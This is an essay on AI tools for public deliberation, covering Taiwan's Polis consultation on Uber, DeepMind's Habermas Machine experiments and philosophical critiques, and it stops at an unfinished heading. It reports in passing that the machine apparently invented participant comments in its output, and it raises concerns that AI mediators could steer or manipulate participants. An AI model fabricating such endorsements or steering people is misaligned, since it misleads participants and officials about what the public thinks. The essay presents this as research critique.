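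In their introduction on Polis, preserved in *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers asked the public whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxis and hire-car firms. They told people to begin with "I feel", to give one opinion at a time and not to ask questions. They said the aim was to find different groups and the opinions they shared, not to count how many people held each view.

The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach others. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes each. According to Small and colleagues, only about 100 people wrote statements. Moderators removed unsuitable statements and the software dropped people who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* claims more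 than 4,000 participants, which neither analysis of the data supports.

Voting opened on 15 July 2015 and lasted a month. The software found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third. One of the two broadly favoured Uber and the other broadly opposed it.

Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* includes translated excerpts from a 2016 article in which Tang told the story. Early on, one group's leading statement, with 75 per cent support, called for Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration. In the other group, 77 per cent preferred Uber to an ordinary taxi when they weren't in a hurry. A week later, the first group's leading statement, with 87 per cent support, called only for the ministry to act against unlicensed vehicles. Finally, 95 per cent of participants across the groups agreed that the government should take the opportunity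 to make taxi firms improve, so that drivers and passengers got the same quality of service as with Uber.

According to Tang, Polis put the most popular statements first and showed how well each did with the other side, so people tried to write statements both sides would accept. The wording made a difference. Small and colleagues report that Uber's opponents tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Uber's supporters and opponents also both wanted safety, insurance and fair rules.

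Tang called this outcome the public's coherent blended volition, after Goertzel and Pitt's idea of a blend that everyone involved accepts. The statement about taxi quality partly fits this description, because it combined one side's liking for Uber's service with the other side's concern for taxi drivers. But people could agree with it without settling whether Uber should be allowed to operate in its existing form.

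### What became law

The organisers used the results as the agenda for a public meeting that August. Tang says they guaranteed two hours of talks between Uber, taxi companies, drivers' associations and ministries. According to the news site Shareable, Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. The taxi drivers' association was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on agreed terms. Taipei's largest taxi company promised better service in return for prices that could vary with demand.

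In May 2016, Taiwan's government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. According to *vTaiwan public participation methods* (2016), vTaiwan's rules required the government to act on each point or explain why it would not. This requirement gave people a reason to look for agreement.

The law took longer. Tang summarised the consensus as requiring Uber to pay taxes, display its drivers' registration and provide proof of insurance. Tang also acknowledged that UberX had not yet met these promises. In a later account, Tang says that Uber now operates as a registered taxi fleet and doesn't charge less than the meter. Taxis no longer have to be yellow, and they can raise prices when demand is high. In rural areas, people who care for the elderly can form co-operatives and use an app to sell rides under the same law.

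In May 2019, almost four years after the vote, Uber said in its *Newsroom* that it was "extremely disappointed" with a new transport rule and accused the ministry of ignoring 7,000 public comments. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, and 7,000 comments don't amount to a majority, but the statement shows that the 2015 consensus had not ended the dispute. It is also unclear how much the consultation shaped the final law, since the ministry might well have required taxes and insurance without it.

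### Users, moderators and the algorithm

Moats and Tseng went back through the Uber consultation day by day, using data that a Polis data scientist had recomputed for them. They wanted to know who or what had produced the two camps.

The moderators had a lot of influence. Their opening question almost invited a yes or no answer. They deleted or reworded statements that were long or unclear, or that contained several opinions. On the second day, they removed four complaints that the government was failing to enforce existing law. A shorter version of the complaint, which Moats and Tseng think a moderator probably wrote, received more negative votes than any other statement.

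A moderator also wrote the first ten statements, two weeks before voting opened. They included demands that Uber pay tax, that its cars be clearly marked and that its drivers have insurance. These demands closely resemble the three points in Tang's summary of the consensus. Another of the ten said that the ministry should crack down on unlicensed taxis. It appears to be the statement that Tang presented as the anti-Uber group's softer position, but it came before the harsher one about cancelling Uber's registration, which dates from the second day of voting. If so, people moved towards a moderate statement that an organiser had already supplied. However, participants wrote about insurance too, and they were free to disagree.

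Polis has no reply button, but users still seemed to reply to one another, posting statements in waves. Praise for Uber's prices, for example, led to complaints about how it calculated them. Some users also tried to change the question, including one who argued that Uber was an IT company, which would have put it under different laws. A vote can't show whether someone agrees with a statement like that or merely thinks it is worth discussing.

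Moats and Tseng found that the algorithm settled on two groups slightly before the statements turned into a plain argument for and against Uber. They suspect that showing people two camps helped to harden the division, but accept that the software may have detected a split that was already forming. Their chart shows many links between the camps, but it leaves out disagree votes, so it may understate how divided people were.

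The developers' figures also give a reason not to take the map too literally. Its first axis captured 22 per cent of the variation in the votes and its second 6.2 per cent, so the map leaves out about 72 per cent. Moats and Tseng suggest that the software should look for at least three groups and take some account of the statements' content.

### How much depends on the settings

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that it was common for results to depend on the designers, as they did in the Uber case. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups, so it would normally divide even a public that agreed on almost everything. Each update also starts from the previous map, and the exported data do not include the earlier maps. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations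 he could compare. He doesn't claim that his grouping is more correct. Anyone can recount the votes on a statement, but without the earlier maps outsiders can't reproduce the groups that decide its score.

Since 2018, Polis has also used a formula to choose which statements people see. The Uber consultation came before this change. Each statement's chance of appearing is proportional to its priority:

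priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here E measures how far the statement separates people on the map, and N is the number of votes it has received. The last term gives new statements a chance to be seen. The first term makes statements that people agree with more likely to appear. If ten people have voted on a statement, P(agree) is 11/12 when all of them agree and 1/12 when all of them disagree. The formula squares the result, so the statement everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to appear next as the one everyone disagreed with, other things being equal.

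This weighting saves people from reading a lot of bad ideas. It could also hide a minority's concern because the first ten people to see it happened to belong to the majority, and make the public look more united than it is. In Gelauff's data, about 82 per cent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, perhaps partly because people like to write things that others will accept. A bug switched the weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with earlier ones to see how much it matters.

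*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions whether the usual method of grouping people suits deliberation, and presents designing a fairer one as an open problem. The archive of the Uber votes already lets readers apply more than a dozen other ways of choosing statements. Some pick the statements with the most approvals, while others pick a set that leaves as few people as possible without a statement they like. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which people felt better represented by a summary built on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

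### Larger consultations, and who heard back

Polis has handled much bigger groups than Taiwan's. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection was run in 2018 by Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement that asked its early supporters what it should stand for. It drew 33,547 participants and more than two million votes. In Austria in 2022, over 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations alongside a national climate assembly, and the results went to the assembly's members. vTaiwan has used a similar arrangement for AI regulation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that Polis found five opinion groups online and that the organisers used the results to guide an in-person workshop.

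Language models now let organisers collect long answers as well as votes. In *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance*, Sarabi (2025) describes several American examples, though he is not a neutral observer because he helps to design California's programme.

- In Fort Collins, Colorado, AI helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. The analysis went to the council and to a civic assembly, which agreed on 22 recommendations.
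- In Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 people said what they wanted from the next 25 years, during which the city expects its population to double. Sarabi quotes a local leader's praise for the technology but reports no cost, no decision that followed and no second round.
- After the Los Angeles wildfires of early 2025, California used AI to analyse over 1,000 detailed responses about housing, insurance and recovery. The findings are helping officials to plan further consultations.
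- In a project that OpenAI funded, 1,500 Americans wrote guidelines for how AI should handle subjects such as medical advice and armed conflict. They used Remesh, another collective response system, and went through three rounds in two weeks.

Only the last of these clearly took the same people through repeated rounds. In Fort Collins and Austria, the results went to a smaller body that had time to study them. This is a sensible way to reach a decision, but it does not let the original participants correct a misunderstanding. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users reached ten times as many people as Bowling Green did, but researchers, not respondents, checked the themes.

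Polis can return results continuously while people are still voting, but few people come back to look. Gelauff found that an average of 8.5 per cent returned for a second session, and the median first visit lasted about four minutes. The true return rate may be higher, because Polis recognises people by browser cookies and can mistake a returning visitor for a new one. Someone who votes on the first day and never returns can't respond to anything people write on the second. In the airport case, the mechanics would probably have voted and left before anyone suggested building on the apron.

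### Who comes, who writes and who listens

Participation in most of these exercises is voluntary. The cross-group score gives some protection against one side bringing in more supporters, because a group gains no extra weight by growing. But it doesn't protect a group that never turns up. If no taxi drivers had joined the Uber discussion, the software would have looked for common ground among everyone else. The software also can't easily detect fake participants.

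Only a few of the people who do take part supply the ideas. In Gelauff's conversations, about 16 per cent of participants wrote a statement, and the typical organiser prepared 23 before voting began. Where organisers let the list grow freely, they still rejected about 45 per cent of submitted statements, and Polis does not tell people what happened to theirs. The typical participant in those conversations voted on only 15 per cent of the available statements. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, this leaves most people's views on most statements unknown, so the map relies heavily on the software's guesses.

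*LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, an online forum post, proposes that a language model merge everyone's written views into one document. Several commenters objected that the public is good at describing problems but bad at choosing remedies. Polis puts both through the same vote, including "I don't feel safe without insurance" and "cancel the company's registration". Ovadya accepts a related criticism, that a single round collects only gut opinions, and writes that important decisions also need slower processes such as citizens' assemblies, in which people have time to hear from experts and each other.

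A government can also ignore even a good result. Sarabi calls an impressive consultation that changes nothing "participation-washing". By vTaiwan's own count, 80 per cent of the 26 cases it had discussed by February 2018 had led to decisive government action. Taiwan promised to act on each point of agreement or explain publicly why not, but most governments that use such tools have made no similar promise. Without that promise, which software can't supply, people have much less reason to spend time looking for wording their opponents could accept.

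## The case for AI that writes statements people can agree on

In a Polis conversation, a participant has to write the wording that both sides will accept, but most participants never write anything. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model does the writing. It reads what each member of a small group thinks about a political question and writes a group statement that all of them might endorse. The name refers to Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

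The machine comes closer to the full loop than Polis or the AI companies' surveys because the same people criticise its statement, which it then revises. So far, it has done this for groups of up to five.

### From five opinions to one statement

A group spends about 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long.
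2. The machine writes four group statements. People rate how far they agree with each one, and rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner, and everyone privately writes a criticism of it.
4. The machine writes four revised statements, using the opinions, the winning statement and the criticisms. People rate and rank these too.
5. Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised winner.

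The participants never talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues call the machine a "caucus mediator", after human mediators who meet each side privately before proposing a settlement.

The machine chooses each statement that people see by using predicted rankings instead of actual votes. A large language model, the writing model, drafts 16 candidates. A smaller scoring model then takes one person's opinion and one draft at a time, and estimates how much that person would like the draft. This gives a predicted ranking of the 16 drafts for each person, and the machine applies the voting rule to these rankings to pick the winner.

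The scoring model is a reward model, but unlike the usual kind, it scores each draft separately for each person. The scores therefore show whether a draft divides the group or is acceptable to everyone.

### The voting rule

Both the simulated elections and the real ones use the Schulze method. It compares every pair of statements and counts how many people prefer each. If one statement beats all the others, it wins, but sometimes none does. Suppose nine people rank statements A, B and C:

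- four people rank them A, B, C;
- three rank them C, A, B;
- two rank them B, C, A.

A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method then scores each chain of victories by the winner's votes in its narrowest victory. A's chain to C, through B, scores 6, while C's direct victory over A scores 5. A's direct victory over B scores 7, while B's chain to A, through C, scores 5. A wins because it has the stronger chain against both B and C.

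The Schulze method also stops similar drafts from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model may write the same idea 16 times in slightly different words. Suppose three of five residents want homes on the airport land and two want to leave it open. The machine drafts three nearly identical statements for homes and one for open land. If people could name only their favourite, each supporter of homes might pick a different version, and open land would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, every statement for homes beats the one for open land three to two.

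### How DeepMind trained it

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that was already dated by the time of the experiments in 2023. The writing model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and the scoring model has 1.4 billion. The researchers trained them on opinions, ratings and rankings collected from 2,473 people, who discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups.

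The researchers kept the writing model's statements that people had rated highly, trained the model to write more like them, and repeated this with new participants. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on LessWrong, reports three rounds, each with roughly 5,000 examples. The researchers trained the scoring model in the usual way for a reward model, on pairs of statements from people's real rankings.

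This specialised training made a big difference. The explainer reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, predicted people's rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the small scoring model. However, the researchers had only prompted Gemini, not trained it for the task, and newer models might do better.

### One group on compulsory voting

The explainer also describes a published session in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The researchers took each of the session's four statements from a different version of the system to compare the versions.

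The full machine wrote the winning first statement, which accepted that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly opposed it. The statement proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion instead. None of the five had suggested this, so the statement synthesised their views rather than just summarising them.

After the criticisms, the revised statements differed from the first winner only in minor details, and the group preferred one from a version that had no simulated election. By the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth still disagreed but had stopped taking part by the criticism round, when an objection could have changed the text.

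### Against human mediators

In the main comparison, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other five members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, without knowing anyone's opinion but their own. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

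Part of this advantage came from length, because the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105. People still agreed more with the machine's statements when the analysis controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion than the mediators'. But the panel saw no reliable difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the group's opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

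The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional. It also had no criticism round, in which a good human mediator might have learned a lot from the group's objections. The experiment does show that a machine can match a motivated amateur at writing a first draft for five people, in seconds instead of minutes.

### What the criticisms added

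Three further experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, used the whole procedure. In the final vote, people preferred the revised statement to the initial winner 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time.

Participants might have preferred the revised statement because it came later and they had put more work into it. To check, the researchers asked another 245 people in 50 groups to write criticisms, then showed them two kinds of new statement, one that the machine wrote using the criticisms and one that it wrote without them. People ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher, even after the researchers accounted for length. This is good evidence that the return step improves the text and doesn't just make people feel consulted.

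### Less divided groups

Before and after the session, the researchers also asked people how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "taxes are too high". They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the share on one side and the share on the other. If four people agree and one disagrees, the gap is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points.

The gap between the larger and smaller sides grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

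In a control experiment with 372 people in 75 groups, participants rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and the gap hardly changed. So people seem to have changed their views because of the group statement, or the process of working on it, and not merely from reading other people's opinions.

The AI may not have been essential. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the discussions where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The LessWrong explainer concludes that the machine and the human mediators were about equally good at bringing groups together.

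Participants reported no change in their views in 60 per cent of discussions and a move towards the group in 30 per cent. Yet in two thirds of discussions, they said the final statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. The AI may have put their view into better words, or they may have come to accept someone else's. These explanations are hard to tell apart, especially if a persuasive AI can be difficult to resist.

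### How much weight the minority got

To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a program that turns any text into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line between a sentence that rejected the position and one that endorsed it, and measured where each opinion and statement fell along this line. They then modelled each statement's place as a weighted average:

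statement = w × minority opinion + (1 − w) × majority opinion

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The weight of their views, w, was also 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

If the minority is at −1 and the majority at +1, a weight of 0.29 on the minority's view puts the statement at 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 moves it to 0.28. The revised statement is still on the majority's side, but closer to the middle. This is probably because the first draft leaned towards the majority, which gave the minority more to object to, and the machine revised the statement in response. This only works if the minority keeps objecting, and the dissenter in the voting session did not.

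The measure is rough, because a text's place on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in people's own ratings of their position. It also doesn't capture people's reasons. A statement on the airport could fall exactly between the two sides and still leave out the mechanics' warning about fuel. Work on generative social choice instead looks for several statements that together cover the range of a group's views.

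People's positions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29 to 32 per cent of the time and the minority 20 to 26 per cent. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority were no more likely to move that way, so seeing the majority's view more often probably doesn't explain the shift.

### A citizens' assembly online

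Most participants in these experiments had signed up through a website for paid research. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

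Division within groups fell by about as much as in the earlier experiments. On five questions, the views of people in different groups also tended to move in the same direction.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage more national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
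| Reach net zero emissions by 2050 | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two rows and weaker for the rest. Views on rejoining the European Union didn't move.

The same model wrote the statements for every group, so a slant in the model could have pushed all the groups in the same direction. The researchers checked whether groups that received more favourable statements became more favourable themselves, and found no clear sign that they did. This makes a simple slant less likely, but the check would not detect a model that argued better for one side while taking a middle position overall.

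The assembly also left out the expert evidence that such assemblies normally hear, and the machine doesn't check facts. If five residents all believed that the ground under the airport was clean, it would probably write a clear, agreeable statement saying so.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the assembly's statements on prisons. The statement supports fewer prisoners, more effort on rehabilitation and punishment in the community, and prison as a last resort for dangerous people. It also allows for new prisons, which overcrowding may require, but not at the expense of rehabilitation. Someone who wanted more prisons could see that allowance as a concession.

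In the raw data, the statement continues with supposed comments from participants, who praise how well they worked together and report that nobody strongly disagreed. The participants never spoke to one another, so the model probably made these comments up. Dong and colleagues had to cut stray text from 29 of the 612 winning statements they studied. An invented comment is easy to notice in a group of five, but each person in a group of a thousand could assume that someone else wrote it.

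### Speed, fairness and scale

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) repeats the original study's claim that the real opportunity is deliberation that is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable". This is a stronger argument for using the machine than its modest lead over amateur mediators. The paper gives the example of how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates discussed the trade-offs over many rounds and produced a widely praised formula, but the process took 20 years.

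The argument starts from a trade-off described by the political scientist James Fishkin. He wants a democracy to combine participation by as many people as possible, equal weight for everyone's voice, and deliberation, meaning careful thought about the issue. Existing methods tend to achieve two of these at the expense of the third.

- A referendum has participation and equality, but many voters give the question little thought.
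- An online forum can have participation and deliberation, but organised or confident people dominate it.
- A deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people study an issue and discuss it, has equality and deliberation, but only for a few hundred people.

An AI mediator could ease this trade-off by giving every small group its own mediator at little cost. It would save a single group little time, because people spend most of the 15 minutes reading, writing and ranking. But a city that wanted to run 200,000 groups in the same week could not find enough human mediators.

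The machine gives every participant an equal vote in the simulated election. Because it uses only rankings, nobody gains influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But the votes are predictions, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that these may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves, so the machine would sometimes cast their votes for the wrong statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

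Designers can also change the voting rule. An earlier version of the system used several rules for combining preferences, from weighting everybody equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Whoever chooses the rule decides how much protection a minority gets, but the public can read the rule and argue about it, which is much harder to do with the inner workings of a language model.

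The argument about deliberation is the least developed. People in the experiments gave reasons and responded to a draft, but they learned no facts that their group didn't already know. Tessler and colleagues propose AI assistants that would brief people beforehand and help them express their views, but warn that these assistants could also manipulate them. Private mediation also gives people no chance to build trust, which may matter more than good wording if they later have to carry out the decision together. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy assumed in the machine's design.

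### From five people to a thousand

A modern language model can read a thousand opinions, but no person could easily check the result. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest 100 online tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. A resident could compare each of these 111 statements with the ten texts it was based on. A city of a million would need six levels and 111,111 statements.

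A rare concern may be lost at each level of merging. If each merged statement has a four in five chance of keeping it, the concern has a 51 per cent chance of surviving three levels and a 26 per cent chance of surviving six. The mechanics' warning would begin at one or two of the 100,000 tables.

How residents are seated can also affect which view wins. If each level followed its majority, a view held by only 216 of the 1,000 residents could win, provided it had six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters. This would be extremely unlikely if seating were random, but not if people chose their own tables.

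Tessler and colleagues also worry that a machine seeking approval from a large group might write short, bland statements. Dong and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the assembly's data. They treated a statement as ambiguous if people would disagree about what it allows in practice. For each statement, they had a language model play 30 people with different backgrounds and judge whether up to 60 concrete proposals fitted it. If a share x of these judgments is "yes" for a proposal, the ambiguity is:

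ambiguity = 4x(1 − x)

This value is 0 when all the judgments agree, 0.36 when nine in ten agree, and 1 when they split evenly. The statement's score is the average of this value across all the proposals.

In groups that had started out divided, fewer people strongly agreed with vaguer statements and more gave lukewarm or neutral responses, while the amount of disagreement changed little. This suggests that a machine trained on people's approval has little incentive to be vague. But the finding is a correlation in groups of five, and the simulated judgments matched real people's only moderately well (a correlation of 0.48) in a separate test on university speech rules.

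### Trials with more at stake

The original experiments tested one round of criticism and asked people for their views straight after the session. They can't show whether a fifth round would improve a statement, or whether people would hold the same view months later. They also didn't test groups of thousands, for whom the tables are still only a proposal.

Newer work has examined parts of the method, but not the whole system with a current model. Dong and colleagues reanalysed the old data rather than running new discussions, and Michiel Bakker worked on both studies, so theirs isn't an independent replication. Tessler and colleagues cite early evidence from 2025 that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, the short corrections that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. They also cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, in which people rated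 discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. That moderator managed the conversation but did not write statements.

A trial with a binding decision would be especially useful, because nothing in the experiments depended on the result. The machine relies on people writing what they really think. A landowner near the airport who expected the final statement to become city policy could exaggerate his position to try to move the compromise closer to what he really wants, or ask fifty friends to submit the same objection. Tessler and colleagues don't know how often people would try this or how well it would work, and they call for tests in which people try to manipulate the system.

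## The case that deliberation cannot be handed to a machine

Philosophical critics of the Habermas Machine deny that people using it are deliberating at all, because the members of a group never have to justify themselves to one another. Testing the machine for manipulation would not answer this objection, which would stand even if the machine reported everyone's opinion accurately.

### Giving one another reasons

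Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a collective decision is legitimate when free and equal citizens reach it by reasoning together in public. Palomo Hernández judges the machine by that standard. Participants write and rank in private, and nobody has to answer anyone else's argument. The machine takes people's preferences as given and searches for a text they will accept, whereas he thinks deliberation should help them work out what they ought to prefer.

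Suppose a resident near the closed airport writes that she wants to own her home so she can leave it to her children. The machine might propose selling some of the apartments. At a meeting, a tenant could ask her why the city should give up public land for her children and not for his. She would have to find an answer or admit she didn't have one. She might still want the same thing afterwards, but each would know what the other was being asked to give up.

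People do change their views in the machine's sessions. Palomo Hernández replies that argument between equals can't explain this, because there was none, and that participants are moving towards a text an algorithm predicted they would accept. One of DeepMind's own results fits his account, since people who only rated one another's opinions hardly changed their views. But groups also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect isn't unique to machines. Participants' reasons also reach others indirectly, when a criticism changes the revised statement.

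The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra adds, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), that friction between people is useful because disagreement and emotion show them what others value. He complains that DeepMind measured agreement but not whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents. Researchers could easily ask participants about this before and after a session.

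The best reply is that most people now take no part in deliberation. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) points out that few people are ever invited to a citizens' assembly, and that typically only about 8 to 13 per cent of those invited accept. For everyone else, spending fifteen minutes writing an opinion and criticising a draft is more than voting requires of them. This is a good argument for using the machine where people would otherwise not deliberate, but not for replacing an assembly that already works.

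Discussion between people also excludes those who lack the right vocabulary, even if they have a right to join. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an EU-funded project that adapts official language for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92 to 96 per cent of sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. A language model can rewrite such sentences and help someone turn a personal story into the kind of argument that officials expect.

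### Whether deliberation has to end in agreement

The name "Habermas Machine" is based on a reading of Habermas in which ideal deliberation ends in agreement. An abstract from the Australian Political Studies Association calls this reading one of the last misinterpretations of Habermas before his death.

Palomo Hernández explains the mistake using a 2022 article by Habermas. Habermas distinguished people who argue to reach an understanding, and are therefore open to changing their minds, from people who only want to impose their position. Deliberation needs the first attitude, but it can succeed without ending in agreement, and Habermas called consensus "unattainable". He thought a decision reached through proper argument should be presumed reasonable, though citizens could still reopen it and challenge the rules of the discussion.

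In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but thinks a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, he argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working things out through communication.

The machine always produces a winning statement, but members can reject it, as one did in the session on compulsory voting. Palomo Hernández therefore overstates his case when he writes that the design rules out ending without agreement. He is right that the procedure leaves disagreement out of the final text. A reader of that group's statement would not learn that someone had rejected it, or why.

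Designers could fix this. Revel and Pénigaud note that the same system could describe where people disagree if prompted to. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that every synthesis include a line naming the conflicts it has not resolved. The airport system did something similar when it reported what residents who wanted the planes back would lose.

### Who chooses the question

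In DeepMind's experiments, a language model generated questions from examples written by the researchers, who then removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. Palomo Hernández objects that this lets a company set the political agenda. One example asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read, but he found none about regulating big technology firms. Another asked whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which may suggest that they have already gone up a lot. He accepts that a group could supply its own question, so his objection applies to the experiments rather than the method.

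The problem he raises about organised groups is harder to fix. The machine collects individuals' views and leaves out the parties, unions and associations that connect a small discussion to the wider public. He and Oleart develop the point in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), which argues against treating political problems as technical ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* also argues that attempts to find points of agreement tend to ignore organised factions competing for power. Taiwan's Uber consultation supports both papers, because Uber and the taxi companies made commitments that a summary of individual opinions could not have made for them.

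Palomo Hernández concedes that many of his criticisms also apply to assemblies run by people. Revel and Pénigaud observe that an assembly's organisers choose the experts, priorities and pace, and that assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they receive. An open interview with a machine at least lets a resident say that the city has asked the wrong question. But a biased instruction to a language model could affect every room in the city, rather than just the one room a biased facilitator runs.

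### There may be no single will to find

All of this assumes that the people have a view to report. Revel and Pénigaud deny that a collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. They give three reasons.

One is that defensible rules can give different results from the same opinions. To adapt their example, suppose seven residents rank three uses for the airport:

- four rank them homes, park, airport;
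- two rank them park, airport, homes;
- one ranks them airport, park, homes.

If each person votes for a favourite, homes win with four votes out of seven. But if a first place earns two points and a second place one, the park wins with nine points to eight for homes and four for the airport. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and neither rule is absurd.

People's answers also depend on how they are asked. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one makes them answer to their neighbours, and the two may produce different results. Revel and Pénigaud see no way to tell which result shows what people "really" want. Theorists have also never agreed on what a general will is.

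They therefore treat every account of the public's will, including an election result, as a "reasonable representation", or what the historian Pierre Rosanvallon calls a fiction. Such a fiction can still be wrong. It has to follow what people think as their views change, and its users have to remember that it is fallible. A report that most of the seven residents wanted the planes back would fail under either rule.

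Revel and Pénigaud think these fictions are useful guides. A fiction could show residents that they share an assumption their politicians have overlooked, or show a council that it has misunderstood a dispute. It could also help people reconsider their views after seeing where others stand. They propose an "AI Reflector", which would question each person, offer opposing facts and experiences, and then describe the agreements and conflicts that remain. They warn that such a system might also steer people's thinking.

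Revel and Pénigaud reject using the Reflector's output as a binding decision. Habermas described democracy as having two tracks, an informal one where citizens discover problems and reasons, and a formal one where parliaments and courts make and justify decisions. Revel and Pénigaud would keep the Reflector on the informal track.

Revel and Pénigaud consider the objection that elections are fictions too, yet they bind everyone. They raise it through Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer interviews one voter and then decides who will govern. They answer that everyone can see how votes count, and can see that everyone else sees it, which isn't true of a language model's synthesis. This is a strong reason not to let the synthesis decide, but a city could still offer residents several plans, written under different rules, and let them choose in an ordinary vote.

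### Do people mistake the machine for a neutral judge?

Even a synthesis that only advises can have too much influence if people think a machine has no point of view. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise this worry about the Habermas Machine in a letter to *Science*. According to the research group MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how developers tuned the model. Other choices might have produced a different winning statement.

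This can't explain a preference for the machine's text when readers don't know who wrote it. It matters when they do know, as they should in any honest public use. Sætra asks whether people would judge the same statement differently if they believed a machine, rather than a person, had written it.

An experiment could test both points. Researchers would give everyone the same group statement and tell a random half that an AI wrote it and the other half that a human mediator did. Within each half, some people would also read a plain account of how the author worked. For the AI, the account would explain that a model predicts which draft people will like, that its developers chose the training data, and that a different voting rule might pick another draft.

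Suppose that, among people who have not read the explanation, 70 per cent endorse the statement labelled "AI" and 60 per cent the one labelled "human", and that among people who have read it the figures are 61 and 60. The AI label would then raise endorsement by ten points in the first group and one point in the second, so about nine points would depend on not knowing how the machine works. If the label made no difference in either group, the worry would be much weaker. Researchers could also use statements that leave out a minority's main concern, to see whether readers notice the omission less often when they think an AI wrote the text.

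Human mediators may also benefit from a false reputation for neutrality. The experiment would show whether machines benefit more. A short explanation would be a simple remedy if it worked.

### Would people take part?

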